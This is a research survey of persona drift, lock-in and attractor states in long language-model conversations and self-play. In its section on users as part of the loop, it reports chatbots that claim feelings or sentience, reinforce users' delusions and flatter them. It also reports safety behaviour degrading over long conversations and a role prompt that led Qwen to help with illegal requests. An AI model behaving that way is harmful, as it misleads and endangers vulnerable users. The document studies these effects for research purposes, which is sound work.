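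## Tracking drift and lock-in over long conversations

Long conversations seem to change characters in opposite directions. A character assigned by a system prompt, such as a vampire or a ship's engineer, often fades until the replies read like the default assistant's. In other conversations, the default assistant gives way to a character nobody assigned, such as a mystic or a devoted companion, and the new character stays. The literature calls both changes drift. The subject of the conversation explains the direction of drift better than length alone does, because some requests suit a character other than the assistant.

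### Following a character from turn to turn

To follow a character over many turns, an investigator has to repeat the same questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this method on finished conversations. Two copies of one model, each with its own system prompt, talked for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the simulated user's message with a fixed test question and had the model answer again. When the system prompt told the model to answer in French, for example, a short program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

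In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to recorded sessions between people and coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands over many steps. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy.

A score at turn 60 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a long context can degrade any reply. Ding and colleagues compared each session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, instead reran their conversations with no assigned character. In conversations made up of ordinary tasks, this baseline also got worse at following general instructions in the later rounds, so part of the characters' decline on those instructions was not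 due to playing a character.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations in which models kept answering in character when asked directly, while the character faded from their ordinary conversation. In the paper's own study, a model played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms from those turns alone, without seeing the character description. These ratings can reveal a decline that a questionnaire would miss, but a lower rating may only mean that the conversation has moved to a subject that brings out fewer symptoms.

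Luz de Araujo and colleagues sent every model the same user messages, which makes the models comparable but means that the user never reacts to their replies. They object that conversations between two models, like those of Li and colleagues, mix the effect of length with the models' effect on each other. The objection is fair, but an investigator who suspects a feedback loop between the character and the user needs both kinds of conversation. If the character becomes more entrenched only when the user can react, the user's reactions are part of the cause.

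### When an assigned character fades

Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. Over those rounds, the model followed its own prompt less and less and increasingly followed the other copy's, which it had never seen. For example, a copy told to answer in French might become more joyful because the other had been told to be joyful. The model is old now, and eight rounds is a short conversation.

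Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, over more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and in others made requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

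The characters' style, knowledge and consistency declined in both kinds of conversation, and more steeply in the task conversations. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model with no character. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the model with no character had dropped by 41% (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). The characters also became safer. When playing Lestat, Gemma 3 at first answered a question about how to cause someone pain, but refused after 102 rounds. Larger models declined less, though even the largest declined measurably. None of the conversations came close to filling the context, so the models could still read the system prompt.

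The vampire faded even though, by round 100, the context contained a hundred of his replies, which ought to make another vampire-like reply more likely. Those replies may well have slowed the fading, but nobody tested this by replacing them. Other influences outweighed any support they gave him.

By the martingale result, the fall has to come from the user's messages or from a departure from the ideal predictor. The messages are a good candidate. A request for a shortbread recipe is more likely to be addressed to a chatbot than to a vampire, so each such request is evidence that an assistant is answering. A recipe also leaves little room for a vampire's manner, and each plain answer adds assistant-like text to the context, after which self-continuation favours the assistant.

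The researchers always took the most likely token, which may also have contributed to the fading. This setting tends to favor whichever character is already more probable, and post-training may well make the default assistant more probable on ordinary requests. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 would show how much of the fading came from this setting.

A character can also disappear because of a software fault. In February 2026 an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord, started to refer to Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces this to the software, which sent Paul's description only when a session began. On later turns the model still received the whole conversation but no longer received the instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the character was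 weakened by a series of repetitive "heartbeat" checks just before the incident, in which a program automatically prompts the agent to see whether anything needs doing. But Paul never disappeared in 46 tests with the description in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident.

When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 in which the description was present on every turn. In the failed sessions, the agent denied that it could reach the user, treated Paul as a third party, or answered a greeting with the code for a routine check. Failures were as frequent after one heartbeat as after fifteen, with all ten sessions failing in each case.

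The result changed when a rich conversation with a human replaced the heartbeats. All 20 sessions kept Paul on the first turn without the description. The conversation alone was evidently enough to sustain him for at least one turn, which is the study's closest result to self-continuation. But the conversation contained both the human's messages to Paul and Paul's replies, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

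Restoring the description brought Paul back in the same conversation in all five attempts, so the system prompt could still reverse the replacement. Correction by the user worked less often. In the original incident, the agent seemed to recover after the user contradicted it, but the same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions, and even then the recovery was mostly superficial. In a further batch, Fraile Navarro asked agents that were chatting normally again, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose description had never gone missing. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring rules for this question after raters disagreed, but the original rules give a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). The study covers one model and mostly one character, but it shows that a friendly, fluent conversation is poor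 evidence that the same character is speaking.

### When the default assistant gives way

To follow the opposite change, an investigator needs a measure of how much a reply resembles the default assistant. Lu and colleagues built one from the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from reviewers and tutors to ghosts and prophets, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every prompt came with the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed replies that weren't in role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector for each role. They did the same for the default assistant. The difference is what they call the Assistant Axis:

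axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

A reply scores high on this axis when the model is close to its default assistant and low when it is closer to the average of the roles.

There is good evidence that the axis reflects a real feature of the models. When the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without labelling which one was the assistant, they found nearly the same direction in all three models. Pushing the activations away from the assistant also made the models more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace. However, a reply's position on the axis shows only how far it is from the assistant, not which character has replaced the assistant, so it can't separate an angel from a demon, which are about equally far away.

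Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users with a short life story and a topic. The tested model had no system prompt. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. In coding and writing help, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far towards the non-assistant end, whichever model played the user.

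The users' individual messages may explain the drift. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or a tighter paragraph kept the model near the assistant character. It moved away when the user described a painful experience, asked what being an AI feels like or wanted a text in a particular voice. This makes sense for a network trained on human writing, where checklists come from helpful professionals, but someone describing a painful experience might be talking to a friend, a sister or a priest.

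The same account fits the fading characters. Requests for recipes and travel plans drew Lestat towards the assistant, and interview questions about his life slowed the change. The two kinds of drift need not contradict each other, because practical tasks favour the assistant whichever character is speaking, and personal questions allow other characters to appear or persist. Subject matter isn't the whole explanation, since assigned characters faded somewhat even in interviews. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of drift with the same models and user messages.

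Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest user message than on where it was before, which would leave a character's own lines with less influence. Using a numerical summary of each user message, they could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

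The regression doesn't show whether the latest message or the model's own earlier replies determine its position, because messages from the same conversation resemble one another. A message about grief, for example, also indicates that the conversation is therapy-like. If the model's earlier replies had kept it in the same position throughout that conversation, the latest message would have predicted that position just as well. A better test would end a therapy-like conversation with a coding question, then compare the model's answers when its earlier replies are kept and when they are replaced.

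One of their case studies resembles half of this test. Qwen's position dropped after a first message instructed it to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Ordinary how-to questions brought the position back up, but only after several turns. Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs, though it had gone along with every earlier request of this kind. The slow return suggests that the history still influenced the model to some extent. But the instruction to play the broker also remained in the context, so the delay may not have come from the broker's own lines.

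The results of Ding and colleagues seem at first to contradict the finding that coding keeps the assistant persona from drifting. They tested 23 models after one long coding session and after filler, and had a judge model score the answers to personal questions from 0 (a reply that warmly recommended Python) to 3 (a reply that disclaimed any preferences). In 17 of the models, the average score was at least 0.3 points lower after the coding session than after the filler. In an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

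Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues measured replies to personal questions that came after coding. A model can write code as the assistant would and still talk about its tastes afterwards. Direct questions about identity still got assistant-like answers, so the change is a looser manner rather than a new character.

The loosening also didn't build up over a session. It was present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way in, and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests the loosening didn't come from each reply pushing the next one further. Compaction, in which the software replaces old turns with a summary, changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average over 169 occasions.

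Ding and colleagues ran the full set of 57 sessions with fewer models. Across those sessions, the main judge found an average gap of only 0.17 points, and five judge models disagreed about whether there was any overall shift away from the assistant. In the comparison of 23 models, most were given a session that Claude had written, so their answers show how they respond to another model's words in the assistant's turn. They may respond differently to their own.

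### Attention, evidence and agreement

Li and colleagues suggest that characters fade because the system prompt receives less attention as a conversation grows. When a network computes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, and the system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If all the weights were equal, the share of a 100-token prompt would fall smoothly, to 10% after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In the head that Li and colleagues plotted, the share instead stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the network's own tokens stay within a narrow range of representations and text from outside widens that range.

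The drop in attention occurs alongside the fading, but Li and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. They plotted an attention head from a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the fading they report comes mainly from a 70-billion-parameter model. A smaller share of attention also doesn't necessarily mean less influence, because earlier replies that follow the prompt can pass its effect on. Most importantly, weakening attention to a system prompt can't explain why models drift away from the default assistant character, because the models that Lu and colleagues tested had no system prompt.

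Accumulated evidence can work in either direction, since plain replies are evidence for the assistant and confiding ones are evidence for a companion. It also explains why the LLaMA model took on its partner's manner, which weaker attention to its own prompt would not predict. But if evidence about the speaker accumulates, its effect should grow with length, and neither the heartbeats nor the coding sessions showed this growth. The discount on repeated evidence might hide some growth, but it is less likely to explain why shuffled sessions worked about as well as real ones.

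Agreement with the user is another possible cause. Leins and colleagues point to research showing that training on human ratings rewards agreeable answers and that more conversation can increase agreement. In a case study by Lu and colleagues, a user kept insisting that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Qwen's concessions grew with the user's pressure, and later replies had to be consistent with earlier concessions. The transcript therefore fits both agreement and self-continuation.

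Edited conversations could separate the three causes. The predictions below assume that each cause acts alone. More than one probably acts at a time, so the relative size of the changes is more informative than any single result.

| Change to the conversation | Weaker attention to the system prompt | Accumulated evidence from the character's lines | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral lines of equal length replace the character's earlier ones | Same drift | Much less drift | Same drift |
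| The user's opinions disappear, but the messages keep their length | Same drift | Same drift if the character's lines stay | Much less drift |
| There is no system prompt from the start | No drift | Drift remains | Drift remains |
| Filler of equal length replaces the whole conversation | Same drift | No drift | No drift |

### The user as part of the loop

A human user remembers the character, reacts to it and decides whether to continue the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled each message for 28 behaviours, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78% of a checked sample. Among conversations where the logs recorded the model, about 81% were with GPT-4o.

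In 21% of its messages, and in all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or consciousness. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed sentience. Such claims may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed in a conversation may also have prompted them. Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

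The users also carried characters from one conversation to another. One person asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. Others used coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. The users thus brought the character's own text into the new context. Because they wanted the character back, it could continue across conversations without the model having any goal of its own. An investigator could paste such a message into new conversations, follow it with neutral questions and measure how long the character lasts without the user's help.

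Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 users, largely from the same support group, to estimate how strongly each side influenced the other and itself. For each chatbot message, they modelled the log odds that it would endorse a delusion:

log odds = baseline + β(user) × z(user) + β(own) × z(own)

Each speaker's z rises when that speaker endorses a delusion and then decays by a fixed factor per turn. A matching equation describes the user's messages. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, with a coefficient of 5.68 and a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence on itself had a coefficient of 1.25 and a half-life of 2.52 turns.

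The reported averages are consistent with each endorsement raising z by 1, and with z decaying for one turn before the next reply. If that is right, a delusional message from the user adds about 1.25 to the log odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional, and one from the chatbot adds 0.95. By the third reply, the user's message adds 0.06 and the chatbot's adds 0.56.

If the user stayed neutral, five delusional messages in a row from the chatbot would raise the chance of another from a baseline of about 7% to about 60%, and a very long run would raise it to about 81%. Even at 81%, a run ends after about five more messages on average, so in this model the chatbot's own messages can prolong a delusional stretch considerably but can't lock it in by themselves.

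Across the logs, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages added an average of 1.09 to the log odds that its next message would be delusional, compared with 0.24 from the user's. A model in which the chatbot had no effect on the user fitted the data clearly worse, so the results support a loop in which each side's delusional messages make the other's more likely.

The 1.09 is the most direct estimate of self-continuation from real conversations with a human, but it could be inflated for several reasons. When the conversation is about a supposed discovery in physics, the topic itself can prompt the chatbot to endorse the claim on every turn, whatever it said before. A user who writes "go on" also helps to sustain the delusion without endorsing it, and that effect may be wrongly attributed to the chatbot. The language model that labelled each message could also see the three messages before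 it, so a delusional message may have affected how it labelled the next. Mehta and colleagues describe their results as statistical dependence over time, not proof of cause, and note that an experiment that induced delusions in people would be unethical.

Simulated users avoid the ethical problem. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports on 300 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with every message rated for paranoia. The chatbot's rating predicted the user's on the next turn (coefficient 0.37), and the user's predicted the chatbot's (0.45), even after controlling for each one's earlier ratings. This shows that such a feedback loop can arise, but its strength depends on how suggestible the researchers made the simulated users.

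Developers have also acknowledged that long conversations are a problem. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the post's example, in which ChatGPT first refers a user to a suicide hotline but eventually gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge gradually. In July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. These statements show that developers see the problem in use, but they don't separate the effect of the model's own lines from the effects of length, the user's persistence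 or an unusual task.

Replaying the recorded conversations, a method Mehta and colleagues propose for evaluating chatbots, could help make that distinction without exposing anyone to harm. An investigator could cut a log off just after the chatbot first endorses a delusion, then compare the model's next reply when that endorsement is kept with its next reply when a sober response replaces it. A simulated user trained on similar logs could then help estimate the indirect effect through the user.

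## Testing whether a conversation has an attractor

When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, they tended to begin with introductions and end with Sanskrit, emoji and silence. Anthropic saw this so often that it described the ending as an attractor. This is a stronger claim than saying that a character drifted or got stuck during one conversation, because it implies that conversations that start differently or go off course will also tend to reach that ending. Testing it requires running many conversations and trying to push some of them away from the ending.

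### Fixed points, cycles and basins

The terms come from the mathematics of systems that change in steps. If x(t) is the state at step t, a rule F gives the next state:

x(t + 1) = F(x(t))

- A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x.
- A cycle is a series of states that repeats after a certain number of steps.
- An attractor is a state, or a group of states, that the system approaches from nearby and returns to after a small disturbance.
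- A basin is the set of starting states that lead to a given attractor.

A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at a fixed point that is also an attractor, and the inside of the bowl is the attractor's basin. A marble on a level table is also at a fixed point, since it stays where you put it. But if you push it, it stays in the new place, so no point on the table is an attractor.

Conversations fit these definitions only loosely. The context grows at every turn, so the full state never repeats, and investigators must apply the terms to a feature of the latest reply, such as its subject or tone. Because replies are sampled at random, a single conversation may keep moving between states even after the share of conversations in each state has settled. An attractor need not be nearly absorbing, since a conversation may leave it often as long as it tends to come back.

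Repeated paraphrasing can produce a simple cycle. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on. The texts eventually alternated between two versions. An investigator who compared each version only with the previous one would conclude that the text never settled, so comparing it with the version two steps back is also useful.

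If the program always picks the likeliest token and each paraphrase depends only on the previous text, a cycle is inevitable. There are finitely many texts of limited length, so the process must eventually produce one again, and from then on it repeats. It is more informative that the cycle has only two steps, which Wang and colleagues attribute to next-token prediction reinforcing itself. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of the original, so texts on different subjects presumably reach different cycles, and there would be many small basins instead of one large one. In later work that Ko and Geiping cite, Tacheny found that the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether repeated rewriting drew texts together or spread them out.

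### A procedure with a disturbance

The definitions translate into five steps:

1. Write at least 20 openings that differ in subject, tone and task. Some should be as far as possible from the suspected attractor.
2. Run each opening about ten times with different random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the program's random draws.
3. Choose a measure of the ending before reading the transcripts, and apply it at several points, such as turns 10, 20, 30 and 60. If the results still differ between turns 30 and 60, the conversations haven't settled.
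4. Disturb some of the conversations that have settled, by inserting a few turns about something else.
5. Stop interfering, and measure how many conversations return.

Most published work on self-play stops after the third step. This shows where conversations go, but they can end up in the same place without any pull towards it. If they all start from nearly the same prompt, they may never have diverged. A fixed-length experiment can also end while they are all passing through the same temporary phase.

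A conversation can also settle without an attractor because evidence about the speaker accumulates. In the earlier example, character A says "x" 80% of the time and character B says it 20% of the time. Suppose a run has settled on A, with a probability of 99%, and the investigator inserts four lines of "y". The probability of A falls to 28%. By the martingale result, an ideal predictor sampled at temperature 1 will then finish with A in 28% of runs and with B in the other 72%. All the runs settle, but they have no tendency to return to A.

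This gives the fifth step a baseline. The investigator measures the share of replies in the suspected state just after the disturbance, and again 10 or 20 turns later. If only evidence about the speaker matters, the share should stay flat on average, so a rise would suggest a pull toward the suspected state.

The conversation might return to cosmic language after three turns about a broken printer because the 30 earlier cosmic turns are still in the context. A second version of the test should therefore delete everything before the disturbance. If the conversation returns only when the old turns are present, they are sustaining the state. If it also returns without them, the printer conversation is in the attractor's basin too, and the cause must be the model, its prompt or its partner.

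### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

Anthropic described the Opus 4 conversations in the model's May 2025 system card, which reports how the company tested the model before release. The researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most of the conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit, messages made of emoji, or blank space that stood for silence.

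The 90–100% figure applies to the philosophical discussion, but some later accounts attach it to the ending. The post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives about 100% for the ending, and Ko and Geiping give more than 90% for the whole progression. Anthropic reported only that "most" conversations had reached the spiritual themes by turn 30.

Word counts from 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long, show that their endings shared a vocabulary. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji varied much more. The most common one appeared in 65.5% of conversations, and a spiral appeared in only 16.5%. The average of 15 spirals per conversation is misleading because a single conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91% of the total. The most extreme endings, which people tend to quote, were less typical than the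 shared vocabulary.

Anthropic also found the state in automated evaluations that gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behaviour. Opus 4 began with a plan involving darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, later wrote that control was becoming unnecessary, and finished with lines about a gateless gate.

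This result is the best evidence that the basin is wide, since planning a crime has little in common with meditation. But the basin has limits, because 87% of the conversations had not reached the state by turn 50. In the other 13%, the auditor may have run out of requests before the tone changed, in which case the task only delayed an open-ended conversation. Checking the auditor's messages just before each change would help show whether this happened.

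The word "attractor" fits where the Opus 4 conversations went, but Anthropic reports no disturbance test, so it is unknown whether they would have returned there after an interruption. It is also unclear how much the ending depends on the fixed number of turns, since copies that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage.

### How the ending changed in later models

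Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude using the same experiment. For each model, the researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of that model. The prompts were variations on an instruction to act freely in an open-ended context.

The main topic depended strongly on the model. It was consciousness in 72% of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common main topic was the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%), which parts of the exchange were performance for Opus 4.6 (46%), and uncertainty about its own experience for Mythos Preview (50%). *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page summarizing these results, reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 35% of Opus 4 conversations. If accurate, this figure is consistent with the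 earlier finding, because a subject can come up in nearly every conversation but be the main topic in only a third of them.

The endings also changed. Long exchanges of celebratory affirmations and cosmic symbols occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1, and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 conversations most often ended with the copies exchanging single emoji (66% and 57%, respectively). With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop talking. In one, the copies wrote a sonnet, said goodbye, and then kept replying to each other's farewells. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

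An attractor belongs to a particular model in a particular set-up, and a result for one version of Claude may not hold for the next. The models shared a lack of direction. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, but it faded within a few turns, and the copies then either tried to finish or fell into repetition. The subject of a conversation and its decline into repetition may well have different causes. Anthropic has not published these figures for every later model. The table of contents of its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 lists no section on self-interactions.

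Another experiment with Mythos Preview suggests that the decline doesn't require a second copy. A user typed "hi" over and over. For about seven turns the model remarked on the repetition. Then it usually began a serial story, which escalated over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The user's messages contained nothing that could have escalated the story, so the escalation must have come from the model's own earlier chapters or from a general tendency to escalate when nothing else happens. The cause of the shrinking is less clear, because the repeated greetings could themselves have encouraged repetition.

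### Debates between copies and between different models

Ko and Geiping tested for attractors in several companies' models by running 20-turn debates on 20 subjects, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. Each debate opened with a neutral message. One speaker's system prompt gave reasons to support a proposal, and the other's gave reasons to oppose it. The speakers were either two copies of one model (self-play) or two different models (mixed pairs). The main comparison includes seven models, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in 10-turn self-play debates.

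The researchers converted every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then subtracted the average embedding for the subject, so that they could compare the manner of a debate about zoos with that of one about uniforms. Because this removes much of what the starting subject contributed, the results concern a model's characteristic way of ending a debate, and conversations that end in the same way may still be about different things.

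A model's endpoints are its final replies, one position for each subject. To see whether different models ended in different regions, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score:

S(basin) = D / W

W is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their centre. D is the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping count any score above 1 as separation and conclude that every model has its own region.

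This score, D/W, can never fall below 1. By a standard identity, D equals W plus the average squared distance from the other model's endpoints to the first model's centre, which cannot be negative. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score 2, so a score above 1 does not show that two models are separated. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which means that the nearest other model's endpoints were closer, on average, to the scored model's centre than the scored model's own endpoints were.

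The models tended to end conversations differently, though with a great deal of overlap. In a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly labels divide a set of points, was 0.066 when the points were labeled by model and −0.032 when they were labeled by subject. The first score is small but well above chance. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to identify the model from its last reply on some subjects and then test it on the others.

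The controls support a modest version of the claim. When the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral discussants, the models still moved towards different regions, so the roles alone weren't responsible. Some debates repeated with three random seeds also ended in similar places, and the broad pattern held with a different embedding method.

An attractor should also bring conversations from different starting points closer together. The table gives the spread across subjects at the last turn divided by the spread at the first, so a value below 1 means the debates became more alike. The last column shows how far a model in a mixed pair moved towards its partner's usual ending.

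| Model | Separation score | Spread, last turn ÷ first | Average pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

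Debates became more alike in only three of the eight models. However, six of the eight have exactly the same spread at the first turn, so that turn is probably the shared opening message, which presumably followed much the same template for every subject. Replies would naturally vary more than a template, so the table may understate how much debates converged in the other five models. Comparing the last reply with the second or third would be fairer.

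### Unequal pull in mixed pairs

In the mixed pairs, the distance between the two speakers' endpoints was on average 23.6% smaller than the distance between the same models' endpoints in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came closest together, with a reduction of 68%, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line between the self-play endpoints of models A and B on each subject and measured A's position along it:

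α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A and s_B are the self-play endpoints, and m is A's endpoint after talking to B. The value is 0 if A moved no closer to B's usual ending and 1 if it moved the whole distance along the line from s_A to s_B. Models also moved off this line, so a mixed debate wasn't simply an average of two styles.

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, and Ko and Geiping conclude that it resisted its partners and dominated all of them. The evidence is clear for four of its five partners. Against Qwen, the difference between the two models' pulls was 0.04, and the confidence interval included zero. The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is especially easy to move is weaker still, because nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini.

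Random variation also raises α. If A's self-play debate ends in an unusual place, another run will probably end nearer to A's average, which can look like movement towards B. If two copies of one model were treated as different models, random variation alone would give an average α of about 0.5. The effect is smaller when the two models' usual endings are far apart. Replacing m with the endpoint of a second self-play run would show how much of each value comes from random variation.

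Random variation can't fully explain the values of α. It should raise α most for models with widely scattered endpoints, yet Gemini Flash had the least scattered endpoints and still moved about halfway towards its partners. Changes in behaviour also point to real influence. A judge model rated how much of each reply was commentary on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku scored highest in self-play, and its partners' scores rose by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they talked to it. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their consensus or merely reinforced it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the insight and began to comment on the conversation in the same way.

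Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku show why testing for an attractor requires a disturbance. Gemini's debates on 20 subjects ended close together, while Haiku's endings were widely scattered. Convergence alone would suggest that Gemini has the stronger attractor, but pairing it with a different model changed its endings much more than it changed Haiku's. These mixed pairs are the closest the study comes to a disturbance, though the different partner stays until the end. Replacing that partner halfway through with a copy of the original model would show whether the conversation returns to the attractor.

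### Explaining the Opus 4 state

Researchers and commentators have suggested several causes for the Opus 4 ending. Ko and Geiping summarise one from Scott Alexander, in which each copy returns its partner's positive tendencies in slightly stronger form. A bias too slight to notice in a single reply could therefore determine the ending. If 1% of the language is spiritual at first and each turn multiplies that share by 1.1, it reaches 17% after 30 turns. With a factor of 1.2, spiritual language would fill the conversation by turn 26, and with 0.95 it would fall to 0.2% after 30 turns.

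A second possibility is that post-training produced a character who is interested in consciousness and turns to it whenever it can choose the topic. A third is that both copies agree with whatever they read, until they have nothing left to discuss and only thank each other. The fourth is falling entropy, a cascade of increasingly predictable text that G. and Lindsey suggested for chat models.

These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results when an investigator changes one part of the self-play.

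| Explanation | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified small biases | Tone down each reply slightly before the other copy reads it | The spiritual language never builds up |
| The trained character's interests | Ask a single copy, in a new conversation, what it would like to discuss | It chooses consciousness straight away |
| Mutual agreement | Instruct one copy to find a fault in every message | The thanks and affirmations disappear, whatever the subject |
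| Falling entropy | Insert unfamiliar text at intervals | The repetition weakens, but the subject stays the same |

Consciousness came up within the first few messages of the Opus 4 conversations, too early for a slow build-up to have produced it. This suggests that the subject came from the character's interests, as does the change of subject from one version of Claude to the next. Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 support this explanation less than their summary of findings implies. The summary lists a preference for philosophical interactions, but when the researchers had the model choose between pairs of tasks, they found no consistent preference by topic.

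Amplification fits the later turns better, where the same themes grew more intense. But it doesn't seem to happen in all self-play. In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level of support for a proposal and did not become steadily more extreme.

Across all the debates between models, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, even though the speakers had started on opposite sides. A debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended in an exchange of compliments. Nemotron had the highest agreement of any model, but its debate about violent video games ended in slogans. Growing agreement may explain why the models stop arguing, but not why one debate ended in compliments and another in slogans.

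The evidence on entropy is mixed. Ko and Geiping found that the variety of words in a reply fell from turn to turn. In GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, consecutive replies also came to share much of their wording. A narrowing loop would produce this pattern, but a short reply also has less variety because it contains fewer words. The explanation also concerns the network's uncertainty about its next token, not the variety of words in its replies. In several cases the replies became no more similar in meaning, so some conversations reused their vocabulary while their content kept changing.

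It's plausible that post-training supplied the subject, agreement removed any reason to leave it, and feedback made the language more intense and repetitive. One of Ko and Geiping's examples suggests that the subject isn't always necessary. Early in a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one speaker was still refining its position in response to the other's arguments. Near the end, the replies included "Stillness shared" and "Here." The researchers picked this single debate as an illustration, but it ended in much the same quiet as the Opus 4 conversations without starting from a free choice of subject.

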